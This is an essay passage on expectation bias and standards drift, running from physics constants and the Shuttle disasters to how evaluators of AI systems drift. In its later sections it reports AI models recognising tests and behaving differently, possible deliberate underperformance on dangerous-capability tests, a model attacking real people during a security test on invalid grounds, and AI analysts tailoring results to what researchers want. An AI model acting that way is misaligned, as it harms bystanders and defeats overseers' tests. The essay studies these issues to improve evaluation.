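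Birge seemed to have good reasons for confidence. His 1941 value combined eight results from six investigators using four different methods, and the results agreed about twice as well as expected from their stated errors. He later admitted that he would hardly have expected all the remaining errors to be in the same direction. If eight errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that they all have the same sign is 1 in 128.

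The results were less independent than they seemed, partly because Birge had reviewed and corrected some of the older experiments. He had also calculated the error of ±6 for the 1935 measurement using only the observations he classed as "good". Including all the observations would have raised the error to about ±13 and put the modern value within one and a half standard deviations of the measurement.

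During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by timing radar signals found that the official speed of light gave slightly wrong positions. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, found that radar distances disagreed with distances measured on the ground. He first looked for faults in his equipment and calculations, and only as a last resort worked out the speed of light that would remove the disagreement. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair's analysis for the Army Map Service implied almost the same value. The ground surveys were a valuable check because they did not depend on the speed of light.

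### Searching until the answer looks right

Bokulich and Bocchi recount an explanation that the physicist Ernest Lawrence gave Birge. A new precision experiment has many faults at first, and its early results are far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and removes faults until the result is close to that value, and then stops.

Suppose the true value of a constant is 100 and the accepted value is 80. A new apparatus has four faults: two raise the reading by 10 each and two lower it by 10 each, so it happens to read 100. The experimenter, worried by the gap from the accepted value, searches for faults and finds the two that raise the reading. After the repairs the apparatus reads 80, and the search ends. Both repairs were necessary, but together they turned a correct result into one that is too low by 20.

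Lawrence's investigator reads every result correctly, unlike Rabin and Schrag's imaginary evaluator, who misreads results that go against expectation. The investigator's bias comes from deciding when to look for mistakes. This is a form of optional stopping in which the experimenter stops checking early, instead of stopping data collection early. A log of each repair, with the readings before and after it, would at least let someone else notice that every repair had moved the result in the same direction.

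In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Jeng describes a physicist whose results changed after he learned of other researchers' findings. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property. Their theory predicted 1, and they obtained 1.02 ± 0.10, although the correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Barnett obtained 2.0 and 2.3 in two sets of experiments. After learning of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

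The same unequal checking can affect arithmetic. Nichols and Hull, the first to measure the pressure of light, matched the theoretical prediction to within 1%. When later researchers corrected several mistakes in the calculations, including logarithms to the wrong base, the gap grew to 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had worsened the agreement instead of improving it. That is plausible, but nobody can now confirm it.

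Physicists compared the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, as defined in theory with the ohm as the US National Bureau of Standards maintained it. Everyone knew the "right" answer: the ratio should be one if all the calibrations were correct. Henrion and Fischhoff found that the results clustered around one more tightly than expected from their error bars, with only a 1 in 200 chance of such close agreement. Results for the other constants they examined usually scattered too widely.

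Even copying down a number can introduce bias. Jeng cites a 1978 review in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal compared what human observers wrote down with what machines recorded, across 21 psychology studies and about 140,000 observations. About two thirds of the observers' recording errors favoured their own hypothesis, compared with the half or so expected if the errors were unbiased.

### Shared inputs and the charge of the electron

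Measurements can also agree on a wrong value even when the people making them are unbiased. Physicists use one another's instruments, methods and numerical inputs, so one mistake can affect many experiments. Bailey found that physics measurements agree better when physicists publish them close together in time, and attributes this to either expectations or common methods. In the comparisons between laboratories, the participants knew neither the expected value nor one another's results, and their measurements disagreed the most. That would happen if expectations hid some of the error in other fields, but many of these laboratories were measuring things like traces of mercury in fish, which may be harder to measure.

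The charge of the electron is the best-known example of expectation bias in physics, though it is mainly a case of measurements sharing an input. Robert Millikan measured the charge by watching tiny drops of oil move through air between electrified plates, and his value was about 0.6% too low. In a 1985 memoir, the physicist Richard Feynman claimed that each later value was slightly higher than the last because physicists looked harder for mistakes when they got a number far above Millikan's than when they got one close to it.

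SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists published values that rose over about three years, when a new X-ray method came into use, rather than creeping up slowly. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan reported 1.592 in 1913 and again in 1917. X-ray measurements gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, slightly above the modern value of 1.602. Three more X-ray values from 1935 lie between 1.602 and 1.603. The list includes only papers that its compiler could obtain, and it has no new measurement between 1917 and 1928, so a slow rise in those years remains possible.

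Feynman's story may still fit the 1928 value. It was measured with X-rays, so it did not share Millikan's main source of error, yet it matched his result and was too low by about four times its stated error. But a single result like this could easily have another explanation.

Millikan's error came from the value he used for the viscosity of air, its resistance to a moving drop, which he needed to calculate the charge. According to NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, he relied almost entirely on a viscosity measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle mistake. When physicists recalculated Millikan's result with the correct viscosity, it agreed with the X-ray value. Anyone who used the old viscosity in an oil-drop experiment would have obtained a charge that was too low, however open-minded they were, so repeated experiments would have seemed to confirm Millikan's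 result. The error went unsuspected for about 15 years.

Millikan's confidence is harder to assess because sources differ on the uncertainty he stated. His result was off by about 14 times the final uncertainty NIST reports, but about three times the larger one SciPython reports.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears whether expectation or a shared input causes it, but the two causes need different remedies. Hiding the expected value from the experimenter, a form of blinding covered in a later section, would help with expectation but would not correct an error in a shared viscosity value.

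### Damage on flights that returned safely

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, and NASA had known for years that they did not work as intended.

In 1977, four years before the first Shuttle flight, laboratory tests showed that a joint in the solid rocket boosters opened slightly under pressure. Two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center urged a redesign, but NASA rejected their advice. On some later flights, hot gas eroded the joint's O-rings or blew past them, and by 1985 this was happening regularly. The problem was known before the Challenger accident, and the presidential Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, titled one chapter of its report "An accident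 rooted in history".

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to that report, describes how officials came to accept the damage. The design did not allow for any erosion, so the first eroded ring was a warning. But the Shuttle returned safely, and at later reviews officials cited that flight as a reason to accept the same risk again. They also claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion on one flight had gone only a third of the way through the ring's radius, while a ring in an experiment had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep.

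Feynman compares this reasoning to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. A safety factor is extra strength that engineers provide for unexpected loads, and a bridge that cracks under its expected load has none left. Since nobody knew why erosion was deeper on some flights than on others, nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight. Officials also used a formula to predict erosion, but it was fitted to scattered data, and actual erosion could easily be twice the prediction.

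The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), named this process the normalisation of deviance. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time they judged a deviation acceptable, they came to regard it as normal, and they compared the next one with that new standard instead of the original design. Feynman is less charitable about the managers. He leaves open whether they believed their own figures, as drift in this report's sense requires, or produced them for an outside audience.

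### What a safe return was worth

A safe return with damage can count for or against the design, depending on how much of the result someone writes down. Suppose a seal that works as designed suffers erosion on 1% of flights and never fails, while a flawed design suffers erosion on 30% of flights and destroys the vehicle on another 2%. (These figures are invented.)

| Record of one flight | Probability if the seal works as designed | Probability if the design is flawed | Likelihood ratio for "works as designed" |
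|---|---|---|---|
| Returned, no erosion | 99% | 68% | about 1.5 |
| Returned with erosion | 1% | 30% | 1/30 |
| "Returned safely", erosion not mentioned | 100% | 98% | about 1.02 |

Someone who is 50% confident in the seal should lower that confidence to 3% after a flight with erosion. If the record includes only the Shuttle's safe return, the same flight appears to justify raising it slightly, to just over 50%.

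Officials could have replied that they already knew the design was imperfect and only wanted to know whether erosion was dangerous. A safe return is weak evidence that it was not. Suppose the chance that an eroded seal would destroy the Shuttle was either 1% or 10%. Each safe return with erosion favours the lower figure by 1.1 to 1, and ten of them favour it by only 2.6 to 1. Even this weak evidence counts only if the next flight is like the earlier ones. One of the worst cases of erosion had followed a launch at 53°F, and Challenger's last launch was in colder weather than any before it.

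Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The 24 safe Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by less than 1.3 to 1, or about one deciban, which Turing thought was the smallest weight of evidence people could perceive. The accident then favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1.

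Better evidence was available before the accident. The range safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials treated the importance of success as if it were evidence of success. They objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

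Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines alone varied just as widely.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only unknown faults | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

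Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' operating record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess works out to at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions. The Shuttle had three engines, but some failures would affect only one of them and leave the crew able to abort. The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than those at Marshall, so the disagreement over risk was not simply between realistic engineers and deluded managers.

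### Changing the definition of failure

The main engines worked on Challenger's last flight. Feynman examined them anyway to find out whether NASA's standards had slipped only for the part that failed, and he found that the rules for turbine blades had declined in a similar way.

NASA first used a civil aviation rule that allowed an engine part to run for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Under civil aviation practice, a cracked blade counted as a failure. But when inspectors found cracked blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. To show that this was cautious, officials cited a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Half of that time, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit. But two other turbines had run for at least 3,800 seconds, and they had 17 cracked blades between them.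 Inspectors had last seen uncracked blades at 1,100 seconds, so the first cracks could have formed at any point after that, and later tests found some at 1,150 seconds.

Finally, officials proposed to count a blade as failed only if it broke completely. No engine had ever failed by that definition, so NASA kept a good record that the original definition would have spoiled. Unlike the people in the coloured-dot experiment, who widened their idea of blue as blue dots became rare, NASA narrowed its idea of failure as cracks became common. Feynman accepts that the new rule might have been safe, since a crack may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch it. But the evidence was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades, none of which had broken off.

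Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in a similar way. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and struck the Shuttle's left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and all seven people aboard died. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the vehicle, but foam had come off on most earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that, because those flights had returned, NASA had come to treat foam damage as a repair job between missions instead of a danger to the crew.

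### Cases whose ending is known

People remember cases like the Challenger O-ring reviews because they ended badly, and cases like the speed of light because the error was striking, so neither kind shows how often experts drift. Jeng acknowledges in the paper's title that the history is a selection, and also quotes a 1980 statement by the Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of particles, that its averages usually change little. Bailey's survey is better evidence of how often drift occurs because it included quantities by a fixed rule, such as having at least five independent measurements, whether or not anyone had found a problem with them.

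Feynman partly remedied this by examining other parts of the Shuttle. He found that standards had declined for the engines, but that the group checking the flight software had kept its standards high. This suggests that drift was not inevitable at NASA, although three parts of one vehicle are too few to show why standards declined in some groups and not in others.

Hindsight creates another difficulty, because anyone who reads the old memos knows which part failed. Suppose fifty parts of a spacecraft have each shown unexpected damage that reviewers accepted, and one of them later destroys the vehicle. The warning about that part looks unmistakable to an investigator who starts from the accident. Before the accident it was one of fifty, and a reviewer who treated each warning as a reason to stop flying would have been wrong 49 times about an imminent disaster. Feynman also found the turbine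 cracks alarming, but no Shuttle was ever lost to its main engines, perhaps because engineers changed the shape and coating of the blades. An investigator can't judge how well warnings predict accidents without a record of the warnings that no accident followed.

### Experiments on near misses

An experiment avoids both problems, because researchers can decide who learns of a near miss and nobody involved knows of a later disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped prevent a failure. They proposed that managers count such events as successes and so feel safer. In one experiment about a space mission, they gave two groups the same data about failures, but only one group read an additional paragraph about near misses. They found that people often regard near misses as successes and then make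 riskier decisions.

Some increase in confidence could be reasonable, since surviving a hazard is slight evidence that it is survivable. But Dillon and Tinsley attribute the effect to the risk people feel, which they distinguish from the risk people calculate. A person can accept that the calculated chance of failure is unchanged and still feel safer. If so, correcting people's calculations wouldn't be enough to stop the drift. However, the participants were responding to a written scenario, with no real spacecraft or crew at risk.

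People seem to do something similar with their own money. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escape flood damage by luck become more willing to let their insurance lapse. These data are less conclusive than an experiment, because some of these people may have correctly learned that their house is above flood level.

A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The O-ring record fit either description, and flight reviewers mostly used the first.

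## Studies of people and models evaluating AI systems

An engineer could measure the erosion on a Shuttle's O-ring with a gauge, and the rubber behaved the same way whether or not anyone was inspecting it. Many AI tests are less straightforward, because the result is often a person's or another AI model's opinion of a piece of text, and some AI systems can recognise a test and behave differently during it. When an evaluator's confidence in an AI system changes over a series of tests, the system may have changed, but so may the evaluator's standards, the AI model that does the scoring, or how much a pass shows about the system.

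### Rating the same idea twice

When an evaluator scores a system higher this month than last month, some of the change may come from the evaluator. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in their own fields from 0 to 10, twice, about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six ideas from an AI system and one human idea based on a recent paper. The human idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know it would be repeated.

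Many raters gave a different score the second time. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 means that everyone repeated their first rating exactly. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating has to change by more than 4.4 points before anyone can be 95% confident that the change is more than noise, so a rise from 5 to 8 could be noise.

The evidence that ratings drifted in one direction is weaker than the title suggests. The average rating of the human idea rose by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change detectably. Some individual changes may also have been justified, since a scientist can learn something relevant in three weeks.

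Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to match the first-round ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but ratings of the unchanged human idea had risen by more than that. After they subtracted each researcher's change on the human idea, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the old one. Many studies would report the uncorrected 0.29-point difference as an improvement.

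They conclude that the apparent gain disappeared. However, the confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the original gain of 0.29. One repeated idea per person is too noisy a control to show that the tuning failed. It did show that the higher scores were poor evidence that the tuning had worked, which nobody could have known from the AI ideas alone.

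### Checking an answer after seeing it

People who check an AI model's work usually know its answer before they start. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on how well people do this checking. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, discussed the question with the AI model GPT-3.5, and then gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time. The model had answered the questions beforehand, and its answers were right on three of each participant's questions and wrong on one.

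An answer from a source that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3. On average, participants multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could somewhat tell good answers from bad ones, partly because the model sometimes corrected itself during the conversation. But their final answers were right 71% of the time, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the model had given beforehand.

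Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. On average, they multiplied their odds on the model's answer by 2.9, while the others multiplied theirs by 5.0. Those who had read the arguments also did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. The two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

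The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated their confidence at the start, after reading an answer from GPT-4, and again after about twenty minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

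After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so some of the increase was justified. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. That would be close to the misreading in Rabin and Schrag's model. Alternatively, web pages may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing some people a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question, then letting both groups research it. Ten people who worked without AI answers were right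 73% of the time, but their scores varied widely, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment.

### Criteria that change during grading

An evaluator's standards can also change because the evaluator is still working them out. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine programmers grade the output of an AI model that picked out names in tweets. The programmers marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen then searched for automatic checks that matched their marks.

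Five of the nine programmers wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output that contained a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to accept outputs in which most of the words were proper nouns. One programmer explained, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call such changes in criteria "criteria drift".

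Unlike drift in confidence, a change of criteria can be an improvement, because people often learn what they want from a system by looking at what it produces. But comparing grades from before and after the change can mislead. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs contain one stray word and are otherwise fine. The pass rate is 70% under the strict rule and 100% under the relaxed one, so an evaluator who relaxed the rule halfway through a series would see a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed. NASA's proposal to count a turbine blade as failed only if it broke completely would have had a similar effect.

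Grading the early outputs again under the new rule solves the problem, but only if the evaluator kept the outputs and not just the grades. One participant instead twice marked an output as bad, without believing that it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more practice, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. Their sessions were too short to test this. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who rated chatbots over several rounds and found that they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round, some raters gave more credit for long answers and many references than for factual accuracy. Designers of evaluation software have begun to plan for criteria to change. For example, *Who's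 Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that helps users develop criteria from examples instead of asking for a complete list at the start.

### Developers who felt faster

People who use an AI tool every day also form a view of it from repeated results, although they may not think of this as testing. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that compared such views with measurements. Experienced programmers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), yet the programmers thought AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026).

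A programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Finishing a task with AI can feel like a success for the tool, but without that comparison it doesn't show whether the tool saved time. Doing more tasks this way would not correct a mistaken belief that it did.

The trial is evidence about how well people judge their own speed, and its 19% figure should not be applied to current tools. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they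 had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant could accept that they had been slower with earlier models but found it much harder to believe that they were slower with the latest ones. They had not yet looked at their own data from the trial.

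In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR suggests that its staff may have been thinking of the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. If so, knowing about that gap made them more cautious, but the survey can't show whether it made them more accurate.

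Few studies track one evaluator's confidence over a whole test programme. Recchia and colleagues recorded confidence three times per question, but evaluators started over with each question. Zhang and colleagues collected two rounds of ratings, and METR compared beliefs about speed with measured times. To measure drift directly, researchers would have to test the same system for months, ask evaluators after every test how likely the system is to be sound, and later find out whether it was. Without such studies, the size of drift in real AI evaluation is unknown, and estimates have to rely on the laboratory experiments and these shorter studies.

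### AI judges as measuring instruments

Researchers often use one AI model to grade another because an AI judge can score thousands of answers cheaply. Evaluators need to know whether the judge would give the same verdict again. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) preregistered how stable a judge had to be before they would use it in a larger study. The judge did not meet this requirement, and they did not run the larger study.

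In one part of the work, the judge read partial solutions to arithmetic problems and estimated the probability that each would end in the right answer. Zhu and Zhang ranked the four solutions to each problem by these probabilities. When they repeated some of the measurements in the same session, the typical correlation between the first and second rankings was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required.

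This result makes the judge look worse than it was. The probabilities hardly moved, typically changing by 0.7 percentage points, but the solutions were so nearly tied that any tiny fluctuation could reverse their order. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the two closest probabilities in a typical group differed by less than a billionth. Zhu and Zhang also simulated averaging 500 judgements for each measurement, but this design fell short of 0.90 in all 500 simulations. They admit that they should have measured the gaps between solutions before setting the standard.

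In the other part, a judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and repeated them exactly the next day. The judge returned the same ranking 78 times, short of the 99 they had required. They first suspected that the company running the model had changed it overnight, but further tests found about 80% agreement both within a day and between days. Models from four providers had similar problems. A likely cause is that servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch slightly alters the arithmetic.

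The same 100 repeats can support very different descriptions of the judge.

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| All ten solutions in the same order | 78% |
| Same solution in first place | 95% |
| Pairs of solutions in the same order | 98.6% |

The right measure depends on what the judge is used for. Someone who needs only the best solution can reasonably use the measure in the second row. But Zhu and Zhang had named the first measure in advance. An evaluator who chose among the three after seeing the results could easily have called the judge almost perfectly stable.

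An AI judge can give stable verdicts and still judge badly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 medical conversations and responses the same but reversed the criterion for judging them, so a good judge should have reversed its verdict. Gemma did so in only 17% of cases and LLaMA in 32%. Another AI model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. If a judge gives the same verdict whether a criterion requires something or forbids it, the verdict has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of whether the response meets the criterion.

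Comparing a judge with human graders can hide this weakness. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements, criticises the common practice of counting how often a judge and a human agree without correcting for chance. If humans approve 90% of answers, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Correlations don't measure how harsh a judge is overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 but differed greatly in how harshly they marked.

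Severity matters most when an evaluator replaces the judge partway through a series of tests, because a harsher judge makes an unchanged system appear to get worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) presents a method for distinguishing changes in the system from changes in the judge. To test it, the researchers altered the judge, either by substituting a smaller model or by telling it to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. Without a special method, an evaluator can have the new judge rescore a sample of old outputs. Like the repeated idea in Zhang and colleagues' study, these outputs haven't changed, so any difference between their old and new scores comes from the judge.

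Five judges that make the same mistakes provide less evidence than five independent ones, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes the correlation between judges' errors in its assessment of reliability.

### When a system recognises a test

Even with a steady evaluator and a perfect judge, a pass can be weaker evidence if the system behaves well only because it recognises the test. In the earlier example, sound systems pass the strong test 95% of the time and faulty ones 20% of the time. If half of all faulty systems recognise the test and always pass it, while the other half still pass 20% of the time, faulty systems as a group pass 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass then falls from 4.75 to about 1.6. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true share of faulty systems that pass because they recognise the test.

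| | No faulty system recognises the test | Half of faulty systems recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4.75 | about 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Confidence after one pass, starting at 50% | 83% | 61% |
| Confidence after three passes | 99% | 63% |
| Confidence after one failure | 6% | 11% |

If a system that recognises the test once will recognise it every time, repeating the test barely helps. The combined ratio peaks at about 1.74 after two passes, then falls to 1.2 after ten in a row, because a sound system occasionally fails while a faulty system that recognises the test never does. By then, an evaluator who didn't know that faulty systems could recognise the test would be almost certain that the system was sound.

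Failures keep much more of their weight as evidence. In the example, a failure still counts 8 to 1 against the system being sound, even though a faulty system that recognises the test doesn't fail.

Recent AI models often seem to recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic looked for this in automated audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had affected what the model did. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that the judge linked this awareness to a particular choice the model made. For three earlier Anthropic models, the share was between 32% and 36%.

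The 43% figure cannot replace the "half" in the illustration, because a system can suspect a test without behaving differently in it. If every system suspected a test and none changed its behaviour, a pass would keep its full ratio of 4.75. Anthropic's measure goes beyond suspicion, but it counts any choice that the judge connected with test awareness, whether or not the choice made the model look safer. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An evaluator needs to know how often a faulty system passes because it recognises the test, and cannot learn this by measuring suspicion alone.

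In its 2026 risk report, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says that its models changed their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognised an evaluation. The company accepts that this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers can detect. It has tried to make tests more realistic by basing some on records of real internal use. It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score would be reassuring.

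Awareness of a test can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model often described the targets as simulated but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

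This affects how much weight a failure deserves. If sound systems failed the strong test 20% of the time because they thought it was a harmless simulation, a failure in the illustration would count against soundness by only 2 to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results support this advice for Mythos 5, since its belief that nobody real was involved was often unjustified.

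### Many analyses of one dataset

Different reasonable analyses of the same test results can lead to different conclusions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a project in which 29 research teams used the same data to study whether football referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not. The teams had made different choices, such as which other factors to allow for. Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices about design, analysis and reporting that an evaluator can make after seeing results.

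AI models make it easy to try many ways of analysing the same data. Bertran and colleagues had four AI models analyse three datasets almost 5,000 times in total. In each run, the model received a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but chose its own method. Some instructions were neutral, and others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two other versions told the model to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, one of them quite aggressively.

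The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was between 34 and 66 percentage points higher with the most aggressive instructions than with those that called the hypothesis implausible. The largest gap was in the data from METR's trial of programmers. Simply calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. An evaluator who mentions a hunch to an AI assistant therefore seems to run a smaller risk than one who asks it to find support. Bertran and colleagues also cite a working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, as evidence that AI models can adjust their conclusions to fit what a researcher appears to want. (To p-hack is to try different analyses until one gives a significant p-value.)

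Another AI model checked every run for invalid methods and invented results. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones. Excluding these runs narrowed the gap in results between the instructions but did not close it, because many of the remaining analyses were defensible and still disagreed. Bertran and colleagues leave open how best to test the checker's accuracy.

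Even without special instructions, an evaluator can get the desired answer by repeating the analysis and choosing among the results, much as developers can choose the luckiest score on a reused test set. Suppose 80% of reasonable analyses support a hypothesis when it is true and 30% support it when it is false. A single supporting analysis then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If the evaluator runs ten analyses and reports only a favourable one, the chance of finding one is 97% even when the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03, slightly lower than for a pass on the weak test.

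Someone who reads only the chosen analysis can't see this, because that analysis may be sound. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the instructions they gave to AI models and the full range of results. The range would show how much the conclusion depends on the method, but the ten analyses would not be independent evidence, because any error in the data would affect all of them.

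## Preregistration, the objections to it, and the audits

An evaluator who runs ten analyses and reports the best one can go unnoticed only because nobody else knows which analysis they meant to run. A preregistration records the planned analysis where nobody can secretly change it, so readers can compare the plan with the report.

Much of the case for preregistration rests on a simulation in *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which Maziarz describes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* The simulation models a psychologist studying an effect that doesn't exist. They can choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, decide whether to take gender into account, and drop one of three experimental conditions. All of these choices are common in psychology. A psychologist who tries them all and reports whatever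 turns out significant gets a false positive more than 60% of the time, instead of 5%.

This makes a significant result much weaker evidence. Suppose a planned test gives a significant result 80% of the time when the effect is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. A significant result then favours a real effect by 16 to 1. With all the extra freedom, researchers would get a significant result more than 60% of the time when there is no effect. Even if they always got one when the effect was real, the ratio would be below 1.7 to 1. A reader who sees only the final analysis can't tell which ratio applies.

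### What goes into the plan

Suppose engineers have fitted a new seal to a type of pump, and an evaluator wants to know whether it leaks less than the old one. The plan might look like this.

| Field | What the evaluator writes | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new seal leaks less than the old one at full pressure | Noticing a difference and then presenting it as the expected one |
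| Sample | Sixty pumps, half with each seal, chosen at random, one run each | Picking favourable cases, or counting near-copies as separate evidence |
| Exclusions | Leave out a run only if the power supply fails | Dropping an awkward result |
| Outcome | Millilitres leaked in one hour | Switching to a more flattering measure, or redefining failure |
| Analysis | Compare the two averages with one named test | Choosing among several analyses |
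| Stopping rule | Stop after sixty runs, with no analysis before then | Optional stopping |
| Evidence against | If the new seal saves less than 5 ml on average, conclude that the change has not worked | Treating every result as support |

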